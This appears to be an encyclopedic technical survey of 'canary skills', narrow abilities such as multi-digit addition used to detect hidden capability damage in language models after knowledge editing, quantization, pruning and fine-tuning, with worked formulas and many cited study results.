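# Canary skills that reveal hidden damage from fine-tuning and model editing

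## What a canary skill is and what it is meant to detect

A canary skill is a narrow ability, such as adding numbers or finding a code in a long document, that developers test after changing a language model because they expect its failure to be a sign of wider damage. Developers often correct a finished model's facts, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware or train it further for a new job, and any of these changes can damage abilities they didn't mean to affect. The name comes from coal miners, who carried canaries underground because carbon monoxide affects the birds before it affects people.

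A developer who tests a model only on a standard exam can miss the damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 changes to the stored facts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The model scored 62.75% on a standard multiple-choice exam both before and after the changes, but it became much worse at judging which retrieved documents to trust, even on facts that Anand had not changed.

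Machine learning also uses the word "canary" for other kinds of tests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a secret sequence that researchers plant in training data to see whether a model memorizes it, and a test question with a deliberately wrong reference answer, which honest reasoning should never match. Passing that question is a sign of a problem, whereas a canary skill indicates damage when the model fails at it.

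### What makes a canary useful

A canary skill needs sensitivity, specificity and predictive value. Sensitivity means that the skill fails early, while damage elsewhere is still small or hidden. Specificity means that its performance holds steady when a change did no harm. Predictive value is how often the canary's failure is followed by damage on other tasks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends judging its own canaries by much the same criteria, detection coverage and false alarms.

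Predictive value is the hardest to get, partly because it also depends on how many of the altered models are damaged. In an invented example, a team alters 1,000 models and 200 of them suffer real damage. A canary that catches 90% of the damaged models and passes 90% of the healthy ones will raise 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 models are damaged, the same canary will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and only 32% are right. A canary that works well after heavy compression could therefore give mostly false alarms after a mild fine-tune.

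### Four ways to change a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is converted into a list of numbers called a vector. Each layer of the model multiplies these vectors by its matrices. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward blocks transform the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. An intervention is any deliberate change to a trained model, and four kinds are relevant here.

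A knowledge edit is a targeted weight change meant to replace one stored fact and leave everything else alone. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built on the idea that a feed-forward matrix W works like a lookup table. A vector k that represents a subject, say the Space Needle, goes in as the key, and the product Wk comes out as the value, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes k by averaging over short texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris". Finally it solves for the new matrix

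Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

which maps k exactly to v and disturbs other stored pairs as little as possible. Here C summarizes the keys that the matrix normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v and the old output Wk. The change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, hence "rank-one". Other subjects whose keys overlap with k also receive a share of it.

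Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended this to large batches in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* with a method called MEMIT, which they used to insert 10,000 facts. MEMIT solves for many new facts together, balances them against the old ones with an adjustable weight, and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model). Developers who receive corrections over months would have to edit the same model repeatedly, one fact at a time or in batches. In this process, called sequential editing, each edit starts from the model produced by the previous edits.

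Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes the vectors passed between layers, with fewer bits. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight. Four bits allow 16 distinct values within a group of weights that share a scale, and three bits allow eight. The crudest method rounds every weight to the nearest available value. GPTQ, a popular alternative, rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error so far. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared 76 quantized configurations in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* and found that four bits usually preserved performance and two bits often wrecked it. At three bits, performance varied greatly with the method, model size and task.

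Pruning removes parts of a model. It can set individual weights to zero or delete whole attention heads or layers. The Wanda method, for example, zeroes weights that are small and multiply weak inputs. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing about a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers made it run 1.30 times faster and cut its memory use from 14.96 GB to 11.71 GB.

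Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. It repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrices and trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to each one, which takes far less computing power and memory. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, often using pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The categories overlap a little. For example, Anand's model with the unchanged exam score received its knowledge edits through LoRA.

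### The usual checks and what they leave out

Researchers who edit facts in a model normally run three tests, which Meng and colleagues illustrate with the basketball player Michael Jordan. After an edit that changes Jordan's sport to baseball, the edit success test measures whether the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". The paraphrase test measures whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded. Locality is the share of unrelated test questions, such as which sport Magic Johnson plays, whose answers stay the same.

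Edit success and paraphrase tests check only the edited fact, so they cannot detect wider damage. In Anand's experiments, edit success stayed at 100% even in models that had dropped to the level of guessing on the exam. The tests can also overstate how well the edit itself worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the near-perfect record of editing methods to generous testing, which usually feeds the model the correct answer token by token and cuts off the output at the correct length. Success rates of about 96% under those conditions fell to 38.5% in realistic question answering.

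Locality tests check questions outside the edit, but only the ones somebody thought to include. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that moves the Louvre to London, after which the model may start to produce "London" in contexts that no locality question covers. A more basic problem is that many locality tests compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset, not with the model's own earlier answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,000 such questions from ZsRE, a standard editing dataset, and found that the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the reference on only about 33%. On the other questions, the edit could not destroy the knowledge being tested because the model never had it. The original MEMIT results have the same weakness.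 Locality after 10,000 edits was 26.6%, close to the unedited model's 27.0%, but a score that low to begin with leaves little room to detect a loss.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each actual next token, so lower is better. It needs no questions or answer key, and *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) proposed it as a low-effort warning that an edited model is collapsing. It seems to work for gross collapse, but it is less sensitive to partial damage because it averages over every token, and most tokens in ordinary prose need neither a rare fact nor a calculation. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compared two damaged versions of Llama-3.2-3B that had the same perplexity, and found that one had lost 3.1 times as much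 accuracy on trivia questions as the other. Perplexity still usually ranked the settings in that paper correctly. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), it failed to give the right ranking for numerical questions about finance. In the same experiments, Wanda pruning preserved much of the models' classification ability while their numerical question answering largely collapsed, a difference that a single perplexity score per model cannot show.

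The change to Anand's model raised its perplexity from 9.80 to 28.96. But random noise that raised perplexity to about the same level, 25.97, cut the exam score to 37.25%. A developer who saw only the perplexity would have known that the model had changed, but not much about what had changed.

The MMLU benchmark consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. It tests whether a model can pick out the right answer, which is easier than producing it. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took questions that Qwen3-8B could answer both with and without answer options, then pruned half its weights with Wanda. For 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones, the pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer produced it without the options.

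GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems, and the model has to write out the final number. A model may fail because it misreads the problem, chooses the wrong operation or makes an arithmetic mistake, and the score does not distinguish between these causes. Correct answers can also be misleading. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports quantized models whose answers stayed accurate while their written reasoning got worse.

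IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required format, so it does not measure the quality of the content. RULER hides items in long artificial texts and asks the model to find, track or count them. It measures how much context a model can use at a given length, but not what the model can do with a real document. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model whose scores on IFEval and a harder version of MMLU rose by less than 1% after training on legal data, while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

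An obvious remedy is to run several benchmarks, as editing researchers now often do, but averaging the scores hides much of what the extra tests reveal. *KLOD* (2026), for example, reports a capability score that averages GSM8K, MMLU and three other tasks. If GSM8K fell from 80 to 40 and the other four scores stayed the same, a five-task average would drop by only eight points.

### Comparing losses fairly

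Any claim that one skill breaks before another requires a common scale, and raw points are not one. Someone who guesses on a four-option test scores 25%. The same person scores roughly zero when the test demands a written number. Retention corrects for this by measuring the share of the original above-chance score that survives:

retention = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

If a model's MMLU score falls from 65 to 45 and its GSM8K score falls from 80 to 60, both scores drop 20 points, but the model loses a larger share of its multiple-choice skill. Its MMLU score falls from 40 points above chance to 20, so it retains 20/40, or 50%, of its above-chance performance. On GSM8K, where chance is about zero, it retains 60/80, or 75%.

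Zhou and colleagues use this formula, with chance set at 0.25 for four options, 0.5 for two and about zero for open answers. Wang and Bagci (2026) also use it in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They could recompute 13 published rankings of fragile tasks, and nine shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format. One of the reversals came from giving Mistral-7B longer inputs, not from changing its weights, but the correction works the same way. The model lost more points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, than on MMLU (34.2 against 20.3), but after correction the loss was larger on MMLU (70% against 48%).

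The formula is unreliable when the original score is close to chance. A small model that drops from 28 to 26.5 on MMLU has a retention of 50%, but a drop that small could easily be luck on a few hundred questions. Wang and Bagci therefore exclude any test on which the intact model covers less than 40% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. On a four-option test, the intact model must score at least 55%.

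### Which skills should break first

Most canary candidates are based on the hypothesis that skills should break first if they need many exact steps or depend on a few specialised components. Addition, for example, needs many exact steps, and one wrong digit or missed carry makes the whole answer wrong, whereas naming the capital of France takes a single, well-practised act of recall. The usual example of a specialised component is the retrieval head, an attention head that copies relevant information from earlier in the context. If a model relies on a handful of these heads for most of its retrieval, an intervention that happens to damage them could remove that skill and leave nearly everything else intact.

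The hypothesis fits results from Wang and Bagci, who damaged models' weights in various ways and had the models add two, three or four two-digit numbers. Each extra number made the task more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage that they could test. Two other results fit badly. When Zhou and colleagues quantized Llama-3-8B to three bits with GPTQ, it retained 84.7% on commonsense tasks and 59.8% on reasoning tasks, as the hypothesis would suggest, but only 57.9% on tasks that mostly require knowledge. Recalling a fact does not obviously involve many exact steps. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that knowledge edits hurt a model's different abilities roughly equally, including its performance on GSM8K. The study compared plain accuracies, so abilities with equal drops may have retained different shares of their original accuracy.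 If the damage is still roughly equal after correcting for this, arithmetic gives no earlier warning of editing damage than any other test would.

A skill that reliably breaks first may still be a poor canary if its failure predicts little about the rest of the model. A skill that depends on a few attention heads may have this problem, because that dependence makes it sensitive to damage but also lets it fail by itself. A failure in multi-step addition could help predict other failures, because errors that build up over many steps plausibly threaten other long computations too.

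## How a small change in the weights becomes a wrong answer

A small error in a weight changes the numbers that one layer passes to the next, which changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The text changes only if a different token comes out on top. The model can go wrong in this way at many points in a long answer, and it can sometimes recover. Quantization is convenient for studying this process because researchers can run the original and the rounded model on the same text and subtract one set of numbers from the other.

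### Signal and noise inside a layer

Zhou and colleagues treat the numbers inside the original model as a signal and the changes that quantization makes to them as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the sum of the squared signal values divided by the sum of the squared noise values. They express it in decibels, a logarithmic scale where adding 10 decibels multiplies the ratio by ten.

One output of a weight matrix is the product w·x of a row of weights w and an input vector x. Quantization replaces w with w + δ, which adds an error of δ·x to the output. Over all the tokens in a text, the SNR of that output splits exactly into three terms:

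SNR = M + S − N

M is 10 log₁₀(‖w‖² / ‖δ‖²), which compares the size of the weights with the size of their rounding error. S measures how strongly the inputs point in the direction of the weights, and so how strong the correct output is. N measures how strongly the same inputs point in the direction of the rounding error, so a large N means that the error has a larger effect on the output. M is the same for every task because its formula contains no inputs, while S and N vary with the inputs each task produces.

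In an invented example, a row holds the weights 2 and 1, and quantization stores them as 2 and 1.5. M is 13 decibels. If one task feeds in the vector (2, 1), the correct output is 5 and the error is 0.5, so the ratio of signal energy to noise energy is 100, or 20 decibels. If another task feeds in (1, 2), the correct output is 4 and the error is 1, so the ratio is 16, or 12 decibels. The second task's ratio is about six times lower, even though the rounding error in the weights is the same.

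In the experiments, using fewer bits mainly lowered M. The quantization method also affected N, and plain rounding did badly on both. Zhou and colleagues also compared three kinds of text: encyclopedia articles, the commonsense test HellaSwag, and GSM8K. GSM8K had the lowest SNR, mostly because its N was larger. This gives some support to the idea that structurally demanding tasks are more vulnerable to the same damage. But the comparison covered only three kinds of text, and none tested factual knowledge, which also suffers badly at three bits.

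The same arithmetic applies to knowledge edits, although the study did not cover them. ROME adds Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to a weight matrix, where k is the edited subject's key. This changes the matrix's output for an input x by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)·x, which is large only when x resembles k. An edit can therefore be tiny compared with the whole matrix and still greatly change the outputs for a narrow range of text.

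### How errors grow or shrink across layers

Each layer receives numbers that already contain the noise of the layers before it. To follow the build-up, Zhou and colleagues turn the ratio upside down and track R, the energy of the noise divided by the energy of the signal:

R after the layer ≈ G × R before the layer + Q

Q is the new noise from the layer's own rounded weights. G is the factor by which the layer multiplies the noise it receives. That noise shrinks if G is below 1 and grows if G is above 1.

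Small differences in G matter because they compound from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers adds new noise of Q = 0.01, R ends at about 0.10 when G is 0.9 in every layer, 0.32 when G is 1, and about 2.0 when G is 1.1. At an R of 2.0, the noise has twice the energy of the signal.

The researchers measured Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, quantized to three bits with GPTQ. Noise inherited from earlier layers was the largest part of the total at every depth. The middle layers of the smaller models kept amplifying it, while those of the larger models mostly passed it on unchanged or slightly weakened. The larger models also added less new noise in most layers. The formula left out some interactions between old and new noise, but it reproduced the observed build-up well, with an R² of 0.98 on HellaSwag and 0.92 on GSM8K on a logarithmic scale.

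The SNR also matched test results fairly well. When two versions of a model differed only in their number of bits, the version with the higher SNR had the higher retention in 98.3% of 177 comparisons. The same was true in 87% to 89% of comparisons between methods. For comparisons between model sizes, accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers summarized the SNR. A typical value across the model's channels gave the right order in about 88% of cases, while a single ratio for the whole model did no better than chance.

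### Which tasks lose most at three bits

Zhou and colleagues made 76 quantized configurations from 10 models. They applied GPTQ to every model at eight, four, three and two bits, and applied three other methods to six of the models at four and three bits. These methods were plain rounding; AWQ, which rescales the weights that matter most for typical inputs before rounding them; and SpQR, which keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. The 11 benchmarks included five tests of commonsense, two of knowledge (TriviaQA and MMLU) and four of reasoning (GSM8K, MathQA, StrategyQA and the harder part of a science exam called ARC).

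Four-bit models usually kept more than 90% of their above-chance performance. At three bits, the average retention of the six models that went through all four methods was as follows:

| Method | Commonsense | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 69% | 48% | 41% |
| AWQ | 90% | 79% | 73% |
| GPTQ | 92% | 78% | 76% |
| SpQR | 96% | 89% | 88% |

Commonsense held up best in all 25 combinations of model and method that the study reports at three bits. Reasoning retained less of its performance than knowledge did in only 15 of them. On these figures, multi-step tasks break before easy multiple-choice questions, but not reliably before factual recall.

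Some of the gap may come from the test format. In all five commonsense tests, the model chooses among two to four answers, while in TriviaQA and GSM8K it has to produce the answer. The groups also differ in difficulty, because the easier part of the ARC exam counts as commonsense and the harder part as reasoning.

Model size mattered as much as the task. With three-bit GPTQ, the smallest Qwen3 model retained 55% of its commonsense performance and 21% of its reasoning performance, while the largest retained 94% and 86%. At two bits, all five Qwen3 models retained less than 9% of their overall performance. A canary adds little at two bits because any test would reveal the damage. It could be more useful at three bits, where one configuration can be nearly intact and another badly damaged.

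### From a shifted output to a different token

The margin is the difference between the log probabilities of the two most probable next tokens. If their probabilities are 50% and 40%, the margin is ln(0.50/0.40), or 0.22 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A token flip occurs when the altered model ranks a different token first, so noise that has little effect when the margin is wide can change the text when it is narrow.

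In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) show that whether rounding noise changes a model's output depends largely on the margin between the top two tokens. They ran a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 GSM8K questions in two 16-bit number formats, which differ only in how they round, and always took the most probable token. The two outputs diverged on 59 questions. The median margin at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the leading tokens were exactly tied. Where the outputs agreed, the median margin at comparable points was 5.9, although the noise accumulated inside the model was about the same in both groups. Once the chosen token changes, the model continues from a different text, and 24 of the 59 pairs ended up with different lengths.

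If quantization adds noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to a decision's margin m, the decision flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. A decision with a margin of zero flips half the time, and one with a margin of 2σ flips about 2% of the time. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this on reward models, which score answers so that a developer can choose the better one. The margin is the difference between two answers' scores. In all 30 combinations of model and four-bit method, at least 89% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had margins that small in 25% of its decisions, compared with 7% for a model with 8 billion, which helps explain why small models are fragile.

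The formula only roughly predicts the number of flips. It predicted too many in all 30 combinations, but for language models that judged pairs of answers, it sometimes predicted too few. In one case it predicted 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%.

Reports on compressed models rarely list flips. They more often give a measure of how far the next-token probabilities moved. If p(v) is the original model's probability for token v and q(v) is the altered model's, the two relevant measures are

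KL divergence = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Total variation is the amount of probability that moved from some tokens to others. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the original model's probabilities to the changed model's, weighted by the original probabilities. Both are zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

Suppose the original model gives three tokens 50%, 40% and 10%, and the altered model gives them 44%, 47% and 9%. The second token is now the most likely. Total variation is 0.07, and KL divergence is about 0.010 nats. If every probability had moved twice as far, to 38%, 54% and 8%, total variation would have doubled to 0.14, but KL divergence would have roughly quadrupled to 0.039.

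The same pattern explains why the number of flips grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. A small disturbance of size ε shifts the margins by an amount proportional to ε. Only positions with margins narrower than this shift can flip, and the number of such positions is also proportional to ε. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so it starts out flat and grows with ε². When KL divergence quadruples, the number of flips therefore about doubles.

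Total variation and flips both grow in proportion to ε, and in practice the two are almost equal. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared them in 802 altered copies of 19 open models, using five collections of text and nine kinds of change, including quantization, pruning, layer removal and random noise. The original and the altered copy read the same text up to each position. The number of flips divided by the total variation had a median of 1.05, and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. At the median, if an average of 4% of the probability has moved, about 4.2% of the leading tokens will have changed.

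The ratio would be exactly one if only two tokens ever competed and narrow margins of every size were equally common. In real text, very narrow margins are more common than wider ones, which adds flips. Tokens outside the leading pair also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation without adding many flips. Felicio found that these two effects largely cancel, so the ratio is close to one, though no theorem requires it to be. Felicio also found that adding equal random noise to every token's score reproduces the ratio to within about 4% on average.

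KL divergence is harder to convert into flips because it is usually reported as an average over all tokens. On GSM8K, the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so a given average means fewer flips there than on ordinary prose. The conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of copies from different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of cases and the lower total variation in 1.3%.

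The square-root rule starts to underestimate flips once KL divergence exceeds about 0.25 nats, and at two bits 94% to 100% of the leading tokens changed. On code, the typical ratio of flips to total variation for one additional model was only 0.91. The nine kinds of change did not include fine-tuning or knowledge edits, and Felicio warns against assuming that the rules hold for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning and knowledge edits are both likely to push a model in a chosen direction, whereas the explanation for the ratio assumes noise with no preferred direction.

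A count of flips also doesn't measure the harm they do. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K and almost the same flip rate. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda pruning raised it by 4.8 points. Many flips replace one acceptable wording with another. In the number-format experiments, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical code for only 26.2% of programming problems, but Du and colleagues found that the two versions either both passed or both failed the tests in 97.6% of cases. Flips can also cancel out. One of the reward models changed 119 of 2,985 decisions after quantization, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

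### How small losses add up over many steps

Suppose a task has N steps, the model gets each step right with probability p regardless of earlier steps, and one mistake makes the result wrong. The chance of success is then p^N. A change that lowers p from 99% to 98% lowers the success rate by one percentage point on a one-step task. On a 50-step task, it lowers the success rate from 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%, to 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%. The altered model therefore keeps 99% of its original score on the short task but only 60% on the long one.

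Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. That length is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of one half, it is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 35 at 98%, so losing one percentage point of accuracy roughly halves it.

This calculation is the best argument for a canary with many steps, because a long test magnifies a loss that a short one would barely show. But it assumes that errors are independent, and real errors are not. If a model with 98% accuracy makes all its mistakes on the same 2% of problems, it will succeed on 98% of its 50-step tasks, not the 36% that independence predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites the success of majority voting as evidence against uniform compounding. When a model answers a question several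 times, its most common answer is more accurate than a single one. This is weak evidence, because majority voting would also help if mistakes were independent. They would tend to scatter over many different wrong answers, while the correct answers would match.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words appeared one by one. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Almost every model got the first step right, but even the best one in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then varied the share of wrong totals in the conversation history. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though each step was as easy as before. For these models,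 p^N is too optimistic if p is measured at the first step. Wrong totals in the history did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer.

A model that corrects its errors is more likely to complete a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a calculation in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. If the model never corrects itself, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting a contaminated run at each step, about 60% survive. Fine-tuning or editing could therefore make a model fail many more long tasks by damaging its ability to notice mistakes, even if its accuracy at each step stayed the same.

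Models seem to correct only a modest share of their errors without outside help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-correction without feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It describes one comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models fixed fewer than 40% of their errors even after being told where the errors were.

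Quantization can also make a model correct itself too much. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) gave 500 competition-style mathematics problems to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. Quantizing the model to three bits with AWQ cut its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and made its reasoning 4.5 times as long. Wrong answers rose from 72 to 265. In 139 of the 265, the model had reached the right solution and then abandoned it, compared with 19 before quantization.

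Probabilities had changed most for tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning, and least for mathematical symbols. This fits the account of margins, because quantization had the greatest effect where the original model was already unsure what to write next. When Lotfi and colleagues lowered the probability of such hesitation words, without retraining, the number of abandoned solutions fell by up to 58%. The damage was extreme in this small model, but a 14-billion-parameter model lost only about 4% of its average accuracy. A canary made of short sums could miss this kind of failure, because the model may still do each calculation correctly after losing the ability to stop.

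### Degraded signal and collapsed computation

Noise can blur the information that passes through a model, or it can stop the model's components from working at all. In an earlier paper, *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these are two kinds of failure or one kind at different strengths. They gave four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, factual statements to complete, such as "The capital of [X] is". They picked out the facts that each original model knew but its four-bit GPTQ version got wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, these were 2,116 of the 7,777 facts the original knew.

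At four bits, the correct answer typically slipped from first place but stayed among the top candidates. At two bits, its rank fell into the thousands, and the models produced common filler words such as "the". In the feed-forward blocks of the two-bit Llama model, more than 30% of the switches that turn lookup entries on or off had the wrong sign, so the model looked up mostly the wrong entries.

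The repair experiments separated the two failures more clearly. Zhou and colleagues copied internal vectors from the original model into the quantized one, one layer and token position at a time. In the four-bit model, a clean vector at the last token of the subject's name in an early layer did much to restore the correct answer, so the later layers could still use good information. Doing the same in the two-bit model had no effect.

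They then repaired the four-bit models without retraining them. In Llama and Mistral they kept the first two layers at eight bits, and in Qwen and Gemma they protected the weights that seemed most vulnerable. This recovered between 34% and 68% of the lost facts. Amplifying the output of the layer at which the model was most confident raised the range to between 64% and 81%. At two bits, neither the same protection nor an established method of compensating for rounding errors restored the models. The damage began early in the network. Rounding only Llama's first two layers to two bits, with the other 30 left intact, cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that the four-bit model still knew.

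The results somewhat overstate the benefit of the four-bit repairs, because the researchers selected facts that the GPTQ version got wrong. The starting score was therefore zero, and any other way of rounding would have restored some answers with narrow margins. A more realistic baseline is four-bit AWQ with no repair, which got 28% of the same Llama facts right. The repaired Llama model still did far better, at 75%.

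A recovery test relies on the same distinction. If a light repair restores a failed skill, much of the machinery behind it probably still works. A failed repair is weaker evidence that the machinery is broken, because the repair may have been the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues define the two failures by the kind of damage rather than the number of bits, so precision alone is not enough to tell them apart.

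All the repair evidence concerns factual recall, where the answer comes directly after the prompt. For MMLU and GSM8K, the researchers compared internal patterns but reported no repairs. Those patterns indicated that the three-bit Llama model had a degraded signal rather than a collapsed computation. Its MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 49.1%, and its GSM8K score fell further, from 56.8% to 10.2%. A degraded signal may therefore be enough to ruin performance on a task with many steps, as the compounding calculation suggests. However, GSM8K also differs from MMLU in requiring the model to write out its answer.

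## Arithmetic after pruning and quantization

Compression often sharply lowers a model's GSM8K score, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model can still calculate. Bare arithmetic tests only that skill. Each sum has one right answer, which a program can check. A developer can also generate thousands of new sums, so a model can't pass by remembering the test from its training data.

### Why carries are fragile

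Arithmetic requires precise values inside the model. Language models write numbers from left to right, so to add 123, 392 and 136, a model must start with the 6 of 651, which depends on a carry from the columns to its right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) express the contribution of those columns as a single number, the carry potential. Here the tens column sums to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

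Wen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B add 10,000 sets of three ten-digit numbers. Most of its mistakes were off by one, and they clustered where the carry potential was close to a whole number. The model behaved as if it estimated the potential with normally distributed noise that had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Noise of that size almost never changes the carry at a potential of 1.51, but it does about 2% of the time at 1.10. If compression doubled the noise, the rate at 1.10 would rise to 16%. The doubling is hypothetical because the experiments did not include compressed models, but the reasoning is the same as for narrow margins between tokens.

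Multiplication seems to fail differently. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got a digit wrong in the right-hand columns, it was usually still correctly odd or even.

Even uncompressed models struggle with long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that leading models of 2025 all did poorly at adding two numbers once the numbers were long enough. Most errors occurred because the model misaligned the two numbers or mishandled a close carry, where a column adds up to 9 or 10 and a small misjudgement changes the carry. These two causes accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. The close-carry errors were largely consistent with independent mistakes, so each extra close carry makes a sum harder. A canary test should therefore use sums that the intact model nearly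 always gets right, and keep the number of close carries constant. Otherwise a new batch of problems may be harder than the last and lower the score of an undamaged model.

### What theory says about low precision

A proof by Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, seemed to explain why low precision hurts arithmetic. They considered models with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for every internal number. Such a model can add two n-digit numbers if the length of its vectors grows in proportion to n². To add a long list of numbers, or to multiply two long ones, it would need vectors whose length grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, a model of constant size can add long lists, and multiplication needs vectors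 whose length is proportional to n².

The proof compares the model to an electronic circuit. A model with fixed depth, fixed precision and a reasonable size can compute no more than a shallow circuit of simple logic gates. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s that such circuits can't solve Majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half of a list of bits are ones. But a model that could add any list of ones and zeros could count the ones, and so could solve Majority. Intuitively, a running total needs more and more bits as the list grows, and no single neuron can store them all.

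The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to compressed models. It restricts the precision of the internal numbers, whereas AWQ and GPTQ normally round only the weights and leave the internal numbers at 16 bits. Both 16 and four bits are fixed precisions, so the theorem doesn't distinguish an intact 16-bit model from a four-bit one. It describes what happens as problems grow without limit and doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail. It also covers only models that write the answer straight after the equals sign, without intermediate steps.

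Feng and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, which could add two numbers of up to 32 digits with over 94% accuracy in either 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. On sums of three numbers and on products, the 16-bit models became less accurate than the 32-bit ones as the numbers got longer. They then quantized Llama-3.1-8B to four bits with AWQ. Its accuracy fell on every task, and by nearly 20% on longer sums of three numbers. AWQ rounds only the weights, so the theorem doesn't explain this drop, but noisier carries might.

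### Removing one layer at a time

Pruning whole layers makes it easier to see where the damage comes from. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each pruned model on GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval+, and XSUM, a test of writing short summaries of news articles.

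Removing some layers, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, made almost no difference. Removing others made the GSM8K or HumanEval+ score collapse, and the depth of these layers varied by model. The summaries stayed largely stable, except where removing a layer made the model's writing repetitive in general.

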